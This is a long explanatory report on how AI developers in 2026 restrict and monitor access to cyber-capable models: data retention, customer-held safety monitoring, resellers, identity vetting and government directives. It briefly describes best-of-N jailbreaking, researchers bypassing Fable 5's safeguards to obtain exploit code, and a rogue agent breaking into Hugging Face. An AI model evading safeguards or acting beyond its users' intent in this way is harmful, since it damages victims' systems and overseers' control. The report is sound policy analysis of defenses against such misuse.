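Most regulated businesses wanted zero data retention, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for Mythos-class models, including the public Fable models, and began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers on every platform that offers these models.

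Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A state espionage campaign or a data extortion scheme may also look like ordinary programming until someone views the requests together. Someone using a company's stolen credentials may likewise send requests that look normal one at a time.

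The rule changed little for individuals, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, which had to turn on storage in any workspace where they wanted to use these models but could keep zero retention in the others. If storage is off in a workspace, the API returns an error for requests to these models.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days but may keep flagged ones for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. Where the retained data is stored depends on the channel, and on Bedrock and the Google-run service it stays with the cloud company.

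Anthropic made a reasonable case for storing data but a weaker one for storing it for 30 days. Help Net Security pointed out that the company had argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but had not argued that detection required 30 days. A patient attacker could spread a campaign over a longer period, while a shorter window might be enough to catch a burst of jailbreak attempts.

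The burden on customers was clearer. A bank that allowed Anthropic to store its data had to tell its own clients, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Anthropic had considered the policy a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors did not follow, and OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

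In September Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it had a replacement ready. The exemption also applies to the Cyber Verification Program, where approved organisations can use every model with zero data retention for internal work. Some customers could therefore use Anthropic's strongest cyber tools without the stored record that it had called necessary in June. Anthropic presumably judged these organisations trustworthy, but that judgement gives little protection if someone steals an organisation's login.

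OpenAI approves zero data retention separately from cyber access, so a Daybreak grant does not include it. A customer that already has zero data retention must meet a further condition, described below, to use GPT‑6 Cyber. For customers without zero data retention, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use.

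### Monitoring data that the developer does not hold

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), keeps the 30-day requirement but lets the customer hold the data. Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The cloud service runs Anthropic's monitoring software, which scans the stored data for stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and software agents that go beyond what their users intended. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described these to Metz as occasional 15-minute scans.

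When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the alert contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team can feed it into its existing incident tracker. The team then reads the underlying conversations and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but neither its staff nor the cloud company's can open the conversations.

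This works best when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose key has been stolen. The bank wants to know, and its analysts can tell whether an unusual burst of requests came from one of its engineers. It works less well when the misuse comes from inside the customer, because a company misusing its grant would receive the alert about its own conduct, and a dishonest employee on the security team might be the person who reads it. Anthropic could still suspend the grant, but without seeing the evidence, so EFS makes the original vetting more important.

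The choice of reviewer came from the customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 organisations, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Many of these organisations have rules on who may read legally privileged or confidential material, and already employ people cleared to do so. Help Net Security cautioned that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their preferences may not match those of smaller firms. A small firm would also have to find someone to handle the alerts.

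EFS is free apart from the cloud company's storage and usage charges, but it limits what customers can do. Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service, which processes large sets of requests in the background, does not accept new jobs, and Claude Managed Agents, which runs software agents on Anthropic's servers, does not run sessions. Both services need to store conversations to work.

EFS entered public beta in late November 2026 on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Because EFS does not depend on Anthropic's reviewers, it could open the Cyber Verification Program to more Bedrock customers. It had not done so by 2 December, when the programme's rules still said that Bedrock customers could apply once EFS became available.

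OpenAI announced its own compromise, Private Safety Processing, in August. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes it as a way to monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. The Stack adds that customers can store the data on their own infrastructure, which makes the basic design similar to EFS. At least some customers can already use it, since by 30 November OpenAI was telling GPT‑6 Cyber customers with zero data retention projects that, if their requests failed, they should check that Private Safety Processing was set up. For this model, then, OpenAI avoids the gap that Anthropic's temporary exemptions leave.

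OpenAI is also testing a stricter form of privacy, called "private inference", with a small number of users. It would prevent the company from seeing prompts and answers even during processing, according to Metz. The entry for OpenAI's own API in the table's "sees the content" column would then change to "no". Any classifier would have to run inside the sealed system, and OpenAI would have to rely on its results without reading the text it classified.

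### What unofficial resellers deliver

Developers' restrictions on countries and customers have created a market for getting round them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models where the developer does not offer it. The seller uses its own credentials and doesn't disclose how requests reach the model. The term excludes legitimate cloud services, such as Microsoft's, and routing companies that publish their suppliers.

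To find these services, the researchers searched the code published with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other code for the same addresses and found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time of writing. The sample shows that ordinary researchers use resellers, often in China, where several developers do not sell access. Attackers do not publish their code, so how common resale is among them remains unknown from this sample.

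Zhang and colleagues then bought access to three popular services, tested eight models on each, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. They used a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its replies to a fixed set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases the fingerprint did not match the advertised model, and in another three it matched but differed substantially from the official version. Two services that claimed to sell GPT‑5 gave answers resembling those of GLM‑4‑9B, a small open-weight model.

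The method is fairly reliable. In tests on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, it was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagging 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model and missing 5% of substitutions. A mismatch did not always mean a cheaper model, since two services appeared to answer requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A matching fingerprint did not guarantee quality either. All three services seemed to supply the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its score on a medical exam fell from about 84% through Google to about 37% through them, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

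An attacker who buys a frontier model from a reseller may get a much weaker one, which gives the developer some accidental protection. The resellers' models were also not reliably less guarded. When the researchers tried known jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three resellers gave less harmful answers than Google's own API. For other models, the resellers' answers were sometimes more harmful than the official API's and sometimes less.

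In November 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 such relays that offered GPT‑6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It compared their answers with the official ones and examined the returned content, the permissions given to software tools, and the bills. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than the official API did. At one relay whose account balance the researchers could check, the customer paid for the extra tokens. A relay's operator controls everything that passes between the customer and the model, so a customer who sends confidential code may face greater risks than an overcharge.

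Both audits tested models that the public could already use, so they do not show whether anyone resells access to Mythos or GPT‑6 Cyber. An approved account for either model would be worth much more to a reseller and would cost more to replace.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) covers projects that repackage free or consumer access as an API for other people. Among the 62 services whose terms were accessible, 58 explicitly banned at least one practice that these projects rely on, and 50 restricted redistribution, but the projects operate anyway. A ban gives the developer grounds to close an account, but the developer first has to notice that one customer's traffic comes from many unrelated people, which is harder if the customer has zero data retention.

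### What control remains when someone else runs the model

Ansari lists twenty ways to control a model in use and asks which are ready. Six monitor use, for instance by tracing requests to an account. Seven verify that the records are true, and seven enforce limits, for example by filtering answers or suspending a customer. Fifteen already rely on technology that at least one of four major providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) uses commercially. Two more could be ready within two to three years, two need longer research, and one is speculative.

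Most of what the five questions cover therefore already exists, at least in basic form. But the readiness rating means only that a provider sells the underlying technology. Ansari separately judged how well each mechanism would hold up against different attackers with different resources. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rated adequate.

| Who is trying to defeat the controls | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
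|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The user | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| The company or state serving the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The second row matters most for channels that the developer does not run. Filters, logs and account checks work only if whoever serves the model keeps them switched on. Amazon has strong commercial reasons to do so, while an unauthorised reseller has none. Ansari rated 17 of the mechanisms inadequate and three only partly effective against a state that serves the model from its own machines.

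These ratings are one researcher's judgements, based largely on the providers' own documentation. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness and gave five of them the same score. The broad pattern is more useful than the individual scores.

Even cooperative companies filter harmful content in different ways. Amazon sells a configurable filter, Anthropic runs its own filter on its servers, OpenAI offers a separate moderation service that customers can call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for several kinds of harm. Monitoring periods also differ. Google documents a standard period of 90 days, and 60 days for models under its Advanced AI Safety Addendum, including Mythos. A developer that wants an access tier to have the same safeguards on every channel has to specify these details for each one.

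A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a computer that can prove cryptographically which software it is running. It could help when a model is delivered through another company's cloud service. The developer could check that the cloud company had loaded the right model and, if the proof covered them, the right safeguards, without seeing the customer's data. Ansari expects this technology within two to three years. Google and Amazon already sell the underlying technology, but none of the four providers has built it into the API through which customers use models.

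The provider of a hosted model receives every request, so each time it can check the user's access grant, run a classifier or refuse. These controls stop working once people can download the weights, because the model then runs on their own computers and no requests reach the developer.

A developer that releases a model's weights for download can attach conditions, but it cannot ensure that they remain effective. Users can leave out a classifier packaged with the weights, and if the developer's software requires a login, they can run the weights in other software. A licence can forbid attacks and give the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but people who get a copy from a friend may never see the licence, and the developer may never learn that they have the model. If the developer trains the model to refuse some requests, further training can remove the refusals. A cloud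 company that hosts an open-weight model can vet its customers, but those it turns away can run the model themselves.

Publishing a model's weights is the last access decision a developer can enforce. If someone finds a new jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can tighten the classifier for every user the same day. It cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to settle before release what those copies can do, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or deleting the relevant modules. Ansari's fallback for models running on private machines is to control the hardware, although how much there is to control depends on the legal exemptions for open weights and how far open models trail restricted ones.

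## Checking who is asking

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose whom to serve, but it needs more than the user's word to decide. OpenAI began by checking government ID. In April 2025, ten months before it opened its cyber programme, it started verifying organisations that wanted to use its more advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation had to present an ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* noted that OpenAI had also announced it would remove accounts in China and North Korea that it suspected of malicious use.

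Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the check was a "baby step". She said criminals can hijack the login of someone who has already passed the check, so companies also have to monitor activity on each account.

The 2025 check linked an account to a person but did not cover the person's occupation. OpenAI and Anthropic also ask applicants to their 2026 cyber programmes which organisation they belong to, what security work they do and, for some tiers, what evidence of that work they can show.

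### What an ID check can establish

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and a secured account before starting the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a check that uses a government ID, know-your-customer (KYC) screening and other signals of trust, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, which verifies identities for other businesses. Anthropic wants the physical ID, not a scan or a digital licence, and may ask for a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

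If the selfie matches the photo on the ID, the applicant is probably the ID's owner. This makes it harder to apply under an invented name and gives investigators a lead after an attack. Wybitul puts the cost at under $2 per user and expects ID checks to serve mainly as an audit trail and a deterrent. The checks cannot reveal intent, since a criminal group can pay someone with a valid passport to apply on its behalf. They also cannot show whether an applicant has permission to test a particular hospital's network.

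OpenAI and Anthropic also check an applicant's affiliation. OpenAI asks a business for its legal name, address and activities and, in some cases, a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant may act for it. It may compare the answers with official records and screen the business for risk, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Anthropic asks for similar details and expects the applicant to use an email address at the organisation's domain. Both companies require an owner or administrator of the organisation's account to submit the application, which prevents other employees from signing up the whole firm.

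A company with a valid registration number may still exist only on paper. Exporters of AI chips have the same problem when they check buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that buyers who want to evade export controls often hide their ownership behind shell companies or other intermediaries. It still recommends checking customers, because the checks can help prevent violations.

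Sean McHale, a technology consultant, told IT Brew that OpenAI's check resembled the KYC rules meant to stop money laundering through cryptocurrency. He was comparing the procedures and gave no figure for how many launderers they catch, so his comparison doesn't show that such checks work. A bank also has an advantage over an AI developer because it sees the transfers it is trying to police. A developer may see a customer write an exploit but not where the customer uses it.

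### Evidence of the work

OpenAI asks organisations about their cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work they want to do. It then weighs the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's identity and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Daybreak Red requires stronger verification, but OpenAI does not say which documents would satisfy it.

Anthropic is more specific about its requirements. Applicants for Defense Access, its lowest tier, must pass the identity or business check, describe their security work and accept the terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that individual researchers would also need a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's instructions do not list this requirement. The evidence needed for Red Team Access depends on the applicant.

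| Applicant for Red Team Access | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old; the team's name, lead and size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and testers' certifications, public work or a redacted test report |
| Testing firm | One of these: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, recent credit for a CVE, or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
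| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with offensive security certifications; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| Government red team | The team's name, lead and size; the same confirmation about approval; and certifications, public work or a redacted test report |

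A *red team* attacks an organisation's systems, with the organisation's permission, to find weak points. A *bug bounty* is a payment to outsiders who report flaws. A *CVE number* identifies a flaw in a public catalogue. *FIRST* is an association of incident response teams.

Credit for a CVE is better evidence of an applicant's honesty than a certification is. The credit shows that someone found a flaw and that it ended up in the public catalogue instead of on the black market. A certification shows skill, which a serious attacker also needs, so it is more useful for separating professionals from amateurs than for separating honest applicants from dishonest ones. Keeping amateurs out still has some value, because a permissive model would probably help an amateur attacker more than it would help an expert.

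Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm with someone other than the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But Anthropic still takes the applicant's word on some important points, such as whether an organisation seeking Red Team Access carries out background checks on staff. An in-house team also confirms that someone will authorise each test, before anyone has chosen what to test. Although a smaller firm's redacted contract shows that a client hired it last year, it doesn't prove that the next target has agreed to be tested. Testing firms need a second approval for client work, which gives Anthropic another chance to ask about this.

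Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems such as power grids, and must explain what they could not do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

### Decision, appeal and renewal

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Specialized Access has no target review time. Applicants for an upper tier who qualify for a lower one can use the lower tier while they wait. OpenAI publishes no target review time and says that buying its products does not guarantee approval.

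If an applicant fails OpenAI's identity check, the system may offer another attempt. OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or say which check the applicant failed. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days and recommends this mainly to those with stronger evidence or changed circumstances. It also has a help form for people whose documents keep failing and an appeal form for people whose accounts it has closed. Neither company describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

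Mistakes happen after approval too. OpenAI admitted a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts it affected. It apologised and told those users to apply again under its current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user said they received the welcome email, worked normally for a day and then became ineligible without explanation. It is unclear from the post whether the same error was responsible.

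Neither company lists an expiry date for its approvals. Both can withdraw access, and OpenAI makes individuals repeat the identity check if they lose access because they weakened their account security. Anthropic moved existing members of Project Glasswing into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. A fixed renewal date would help with problems that build up slowly, such as a firm losing its certified testers or giving up security work. The published rules don't require the developer to review the firm again when that happens.

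### What the errors add up to

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply for a tier and 1% of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. Then 10 of the 100 malicious applicants get in, along with 9,405 of the 9,900 honest ones. The other 495 honest applicants are rejected.

Let h be the harm that one malicious user would do without the tier, and let k be the number by which the tier multiplies that harm. The ten malicious users would have done 10h of harm anyway and now do 10kh, so the tier adds

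10kh − 10h = 10(k − 1)h

More generally, for N applicants, a malicious share m and a detection rate d, the added harm is N × m × (1 − d) × (k − 1) × h. The next table varies m and d and holds the wrongful rejection rate at 5%.

| Malicious share | Detection rate | Malicious users admitted | Honest users admitted | Honest users rejected | Added harm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 9,405 | 495 | 10(k − 1)h |
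| 1% | 99% | 1 | 9,405 | 495 | (k − 1)h |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 9,405 | 495 | 50(k − 1)h |
| 0.2% | 90% | 2 | 9,481 | 499 | 2(k − 1)h |
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 9,025 | 475 | 50(k − 1)h |
| 5% | 50% | 250 | 9,025 | 475 | 250(k − 1)h |

The harm depends on the share of attackers that vetting misses. If detection falls from 90% to 80%, twice as many malicious users get in. In the first row, about 85% of rejected applicants are honest (495 of 585) because honest applicants are so much more common, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

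Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on b, the benefit of the tier to one honest user. With the first row's numbers, vetting prevents 90(k − 1)h of harm but gives up 495b of benefit, so it beats opening the tier to every applicant if (k − 1)h is more than 5.5b. Offering the vetted tier beats not offering it if (k − 1)h is less than about 940b. Between those limits, vetting is the best of the three options, and the range is wide enough that a developer can justify vetting without knowing the exact harm. At 50% detection, the upper limit falls to about 188b.

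One published test allows a rough estimate of k. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 with each tier's safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for a user outside the programme. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. If harm were proportional to the number of successful attempts, Red Team Access would multiply the harm a malicious Defense user could do by 8.5. Moving ten such users from Defense Access to Red Team Access would add 75 times the harm that one of them could do with Defense Access.

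The same test cannot give a value of k for the step from no access to Defense Access, because it counts no successes without access, so any success with access would make k infinite. In practice, an attacker Anthropic turns away will use something else, perhaps an open-weight model, so h is above zero. As freely available models improve, h rises and k falls towards 1.

If everyone whom vetting rejects tries once more, and the second result is independent of the first, the number of honest people still rejected falls from 495 to about 25, while the number of malicious users admitted rises from 10 to 19. After five tries, 41 of the 100 malicious applicants would be admitted. Real attempts are not independent, since an honest tester without a certificate will fail for the same reason each time. An attacker's attempts are closer to independent if each is made under a new identity. Retries therefore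 do less damage when a developer links them to the same person. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation and may block those who attempt more.

The example also assumes that every malicious user does equal harm. Those who get past a good check are probably better organised than those it stops, so the ten who get in could do more than a tenth of the harm that all 100 would have done. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on other safeguards. Neither company has published its detection or wrongful rejection rate.

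### Defenders without credentials

Many capable defenders do not fit the categories. An independent researcher cannot apply for the upper tier of either programme, however good their record. Anthropic's one-year rule excludes a testing firm that opened six months ago unless it has an accreditation, a recent CVE credit or another accepted proof. Wybitul acknowledges that professional certificates are not available in every country and suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve some people by hand in the meantime. Daybreak is not available everywhere, and nationality and ownership can also exclude people.

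Both companies answer that the lower tiers are for such people. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. When OpenAI was opening the programme to state and local governments, Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said that access should not be only for "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*).

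Wybitul replies more generally that nobody loses if a developer requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, because a legitimate user can still accept the refusal or get verified. This holds only if the public limits stay the same, and a developer that can verify users may feel freer to tighten them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models block most cyber work, although they still handle tasks such as code review and patching known flaws. A defender outside the programme therefore loses access to a good deal of help.

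In July 2026, a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost* reports that leading US models refused to analyse data from the attack, so the company used GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme afterwards. Even a two-day review would have been too slow during the attack, so a company has to apply before it needs access. The example's count of 495 rejected applicants therefore understates the harm, because it leaves out honest defenders who never applied.

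Some researchers have permanently switched to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). The developer whose model they left can then no longer see their work or learn from it where its safeguards are too strict.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* goes further and argues for giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users get them too, because adversaries will eventually have advanced AI of their own. In the example, this means predicting that k is close to 1. If so, vetting prevents too little harm to justify rejecting 495 defenders. The argument is much weaker for a model well ahead of anything an attacker can get elsewhere, which is usually the kind developers restrict.

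### Passports and faces on file

Identity checks create a store of sensitive data. Anthropic's process turns the selfie into a template of the applicant's facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Unlike a password, a face is difficult to change after a leak. The messaging service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then reversed the decision after users objected to giving it their IDs. Users also objected to Persona's investors, who include Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel.

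Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic neither copies them to its own systems nor trains models on them. Anthropic's staff can open the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, and its contracts limit what Persona may do with the data. Storing the images with Persona protects them from a break-in at Anthropic, but a break-in at Persona could expose applicants from many companies at once. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about this concentration of identity data with vendors. It also notes that Anthropic does not say how long Persona keeps the data.

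Vetting also links a person's requests to their real name. Wybitul calls this a surveillance risk and recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' privacy. The risk is greater in a cyber programme that also stores prompts, because the records could show which researcher was working on an unpatched flaw, and in whose software.

### Criteria that applicants cannot see

Despite OpenAI's promise of clear, objective criteria, applicants who fail get no details. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a self-described certified bug bounty hunter, reported that his ID check kept failing. Another forum user replied that the check had worked on an Apple device after trouble with Windows and Android. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* is by a user who had held access since April but whose work email was not eligible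 for the new account security. On the advice of OpenAI's support staff, he opened a personal account and passed Persona's check, but OpenAI's system still rejected him. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person may be the reason, but the message he received did not include one. These cases show that an honest applicant may fail for reasons unrelated to security work and have no way to find out why. They cannot show how common wrongful rejections are, because the people who post on support forums are the ones with problems.

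OpenAI has a practical reason to keep the causes of rejection secret, since an attacker who learned that a suspicious device had caused the rejection would come back with another device. This argument applies to signals that are easy to change, but it is much weaker for professional evidence, because knowing that Anthropic accepts a CVE credit does not make one easy to earn. Anthropic publishes its evidence lists, so honest applicants know what to prepare, and it keeps some discretion by warning that matching a list does not guarantee approval. OpenAI could publish a similar list for Daybreak Red and still keep its fraud signals secret.

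## Restricting access by country, ownership and government approval

A developer can deny applicants access because of their origin, even if they pass every check of identity and professional skill. It can test origin by location, nationality, ownership or controlling government, and the same applicant may pass some of these tests and fail others.

### One company, four answers

Northgate is a hypothetical London firm that tests the security of banks and hospitals. A company headquartered in Beijing owns 40% of it, and Northgate's British founders own the rest. Most of the staff are British, but one tester is American. A subsidiary in Shenzhen maintains the servers that store the firm's prompts and reports.

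| Test | What the developer looks at | Northgate's result |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the request | Network address, billing country | London passes, Shenzhen fails |
| User's nationality | Passport | If only US nationals qualify, the American tester passes and her colleagues fail |
| Company's ownership | Share register, voting rights | Passes a majority threshold, unless the Beijing company has control by other means |
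| Government able to compel it | Laws that bind the firm, its parent and its staff | Doubtful, because Chinese authorities could order the Shenzhen staff to hand over data |

Location is the easiest thing to check, and providers can check it on every request, but users can disguise it. Providers can check nationality from a passport, but it is weak evidence of whom someone works for. An ownership check catches a restricted company operating from an allowed country, provided the share register lists the real owners.

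Who can compel the company is the question closest to what security officials fear, but no document settles it. British authorities can also order a London firm to hand over data, so a developer that applies this test has to decide which governments it trusts. The results of the ownership and compulsion tests can also change independently. If the Beijing company raised its stake to 51%, Northgate would fail the ownership test even though the same people were doing the same work. If Northgate moved its servers from Shenzhen to London, it would be harder for Chinese authorities to compel, but its ownership would stay the same.

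### Anthropic's rules on ownership and compelled access

Anthropic's terms already barred use from unsupported regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the organisations operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that the ban includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in those regions.

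Majority ownership is enough for a ban, but a smaller stake may be too. Northgate, which is 40% owned by a Beijing company, would avoid a ban if its founders controlled the board. It would probably be banned if the Beijing company had the right to appoint most of the directors.

Indirect ownership is harder to measure. Suppose the Beijing company owned 60% of a holding company that owned 60% of Northgate. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, which is below the threshold, but the Beijing company would still control Northgate through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether to multiply stakes or trace control, although tracing fits its emphasis on control.

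Anthropic's main argument was that companies controlled by authoritarian states may be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. Ownership is an imperfect proxy for that risk. A rule based on ownership would not cover a British-owned firm with a large engineering office in Shenzhen, but would cover a majority-owned subsidiary that keeps its data from its parent.

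Anthropic also wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Preventing this serves the company's commercial interests as well as national security. But the rule could also affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which describes it as the first public move by a major US AI firm to formally block customers because of foreign ownership.

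By October 2026, Anthropic had added broader criteria for its Cyber Verification Program, including an applicant's legal and regulatory environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability to another use or user, and the risk that someone could compel access. These criteria have no percentage threshold and name no country. They would let Anthropic reject Northgate because of its Shenzhen servers even though it passed the ownership rule, but they also make the result harder for Northgate to predict.

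Anthropic also takes "a more cautious approach" to applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capability. As written, this applies to American defence contractors as well as foreign ones, but it doesn't ban either.

### The executive order of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, developers mostly made these decisions themselves. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that offered the US government a role in them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier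 models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help select. The 30 days come before this limited release, although some news reports described them as a review before public release.

A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

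The section on frontier models bars its own use to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model, but it does not limit other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two models under export-control powers.

### The ban on foreign nationals

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government directed it to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered the company's own foreign employees.

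Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A location filter would not have been enough, because the directive covered a French engineer in California but not an American in Paris. Many people also used the models through other companies' products, where Anthropic knew the business customer but not the individual user. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

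The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders with the report could repeat the comparison.

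Nationality was a poor filter for this problem. A jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality, so the directive would have shut out foreign defenders while letting American attackers continue. A better classifier can block those attackers without shutting out the defenders. Anthropic trained one that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding.

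### Twenty approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 customers it did not name. The Trump administration had approved them, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI described them more mildly, as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

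The difference matters because a government that receives a list may have no power to change it. Most reporting supports the stronger reading, that officials decided who got access. The Next Web (2026) cited Bloomberg's account that officials approved access customer by customer, and Quartz (2026) described a "government-curated access list" that went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company did not consider the arrangement sustainable.

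On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because officials could review a short list of American organisations but not each of Fable's users.

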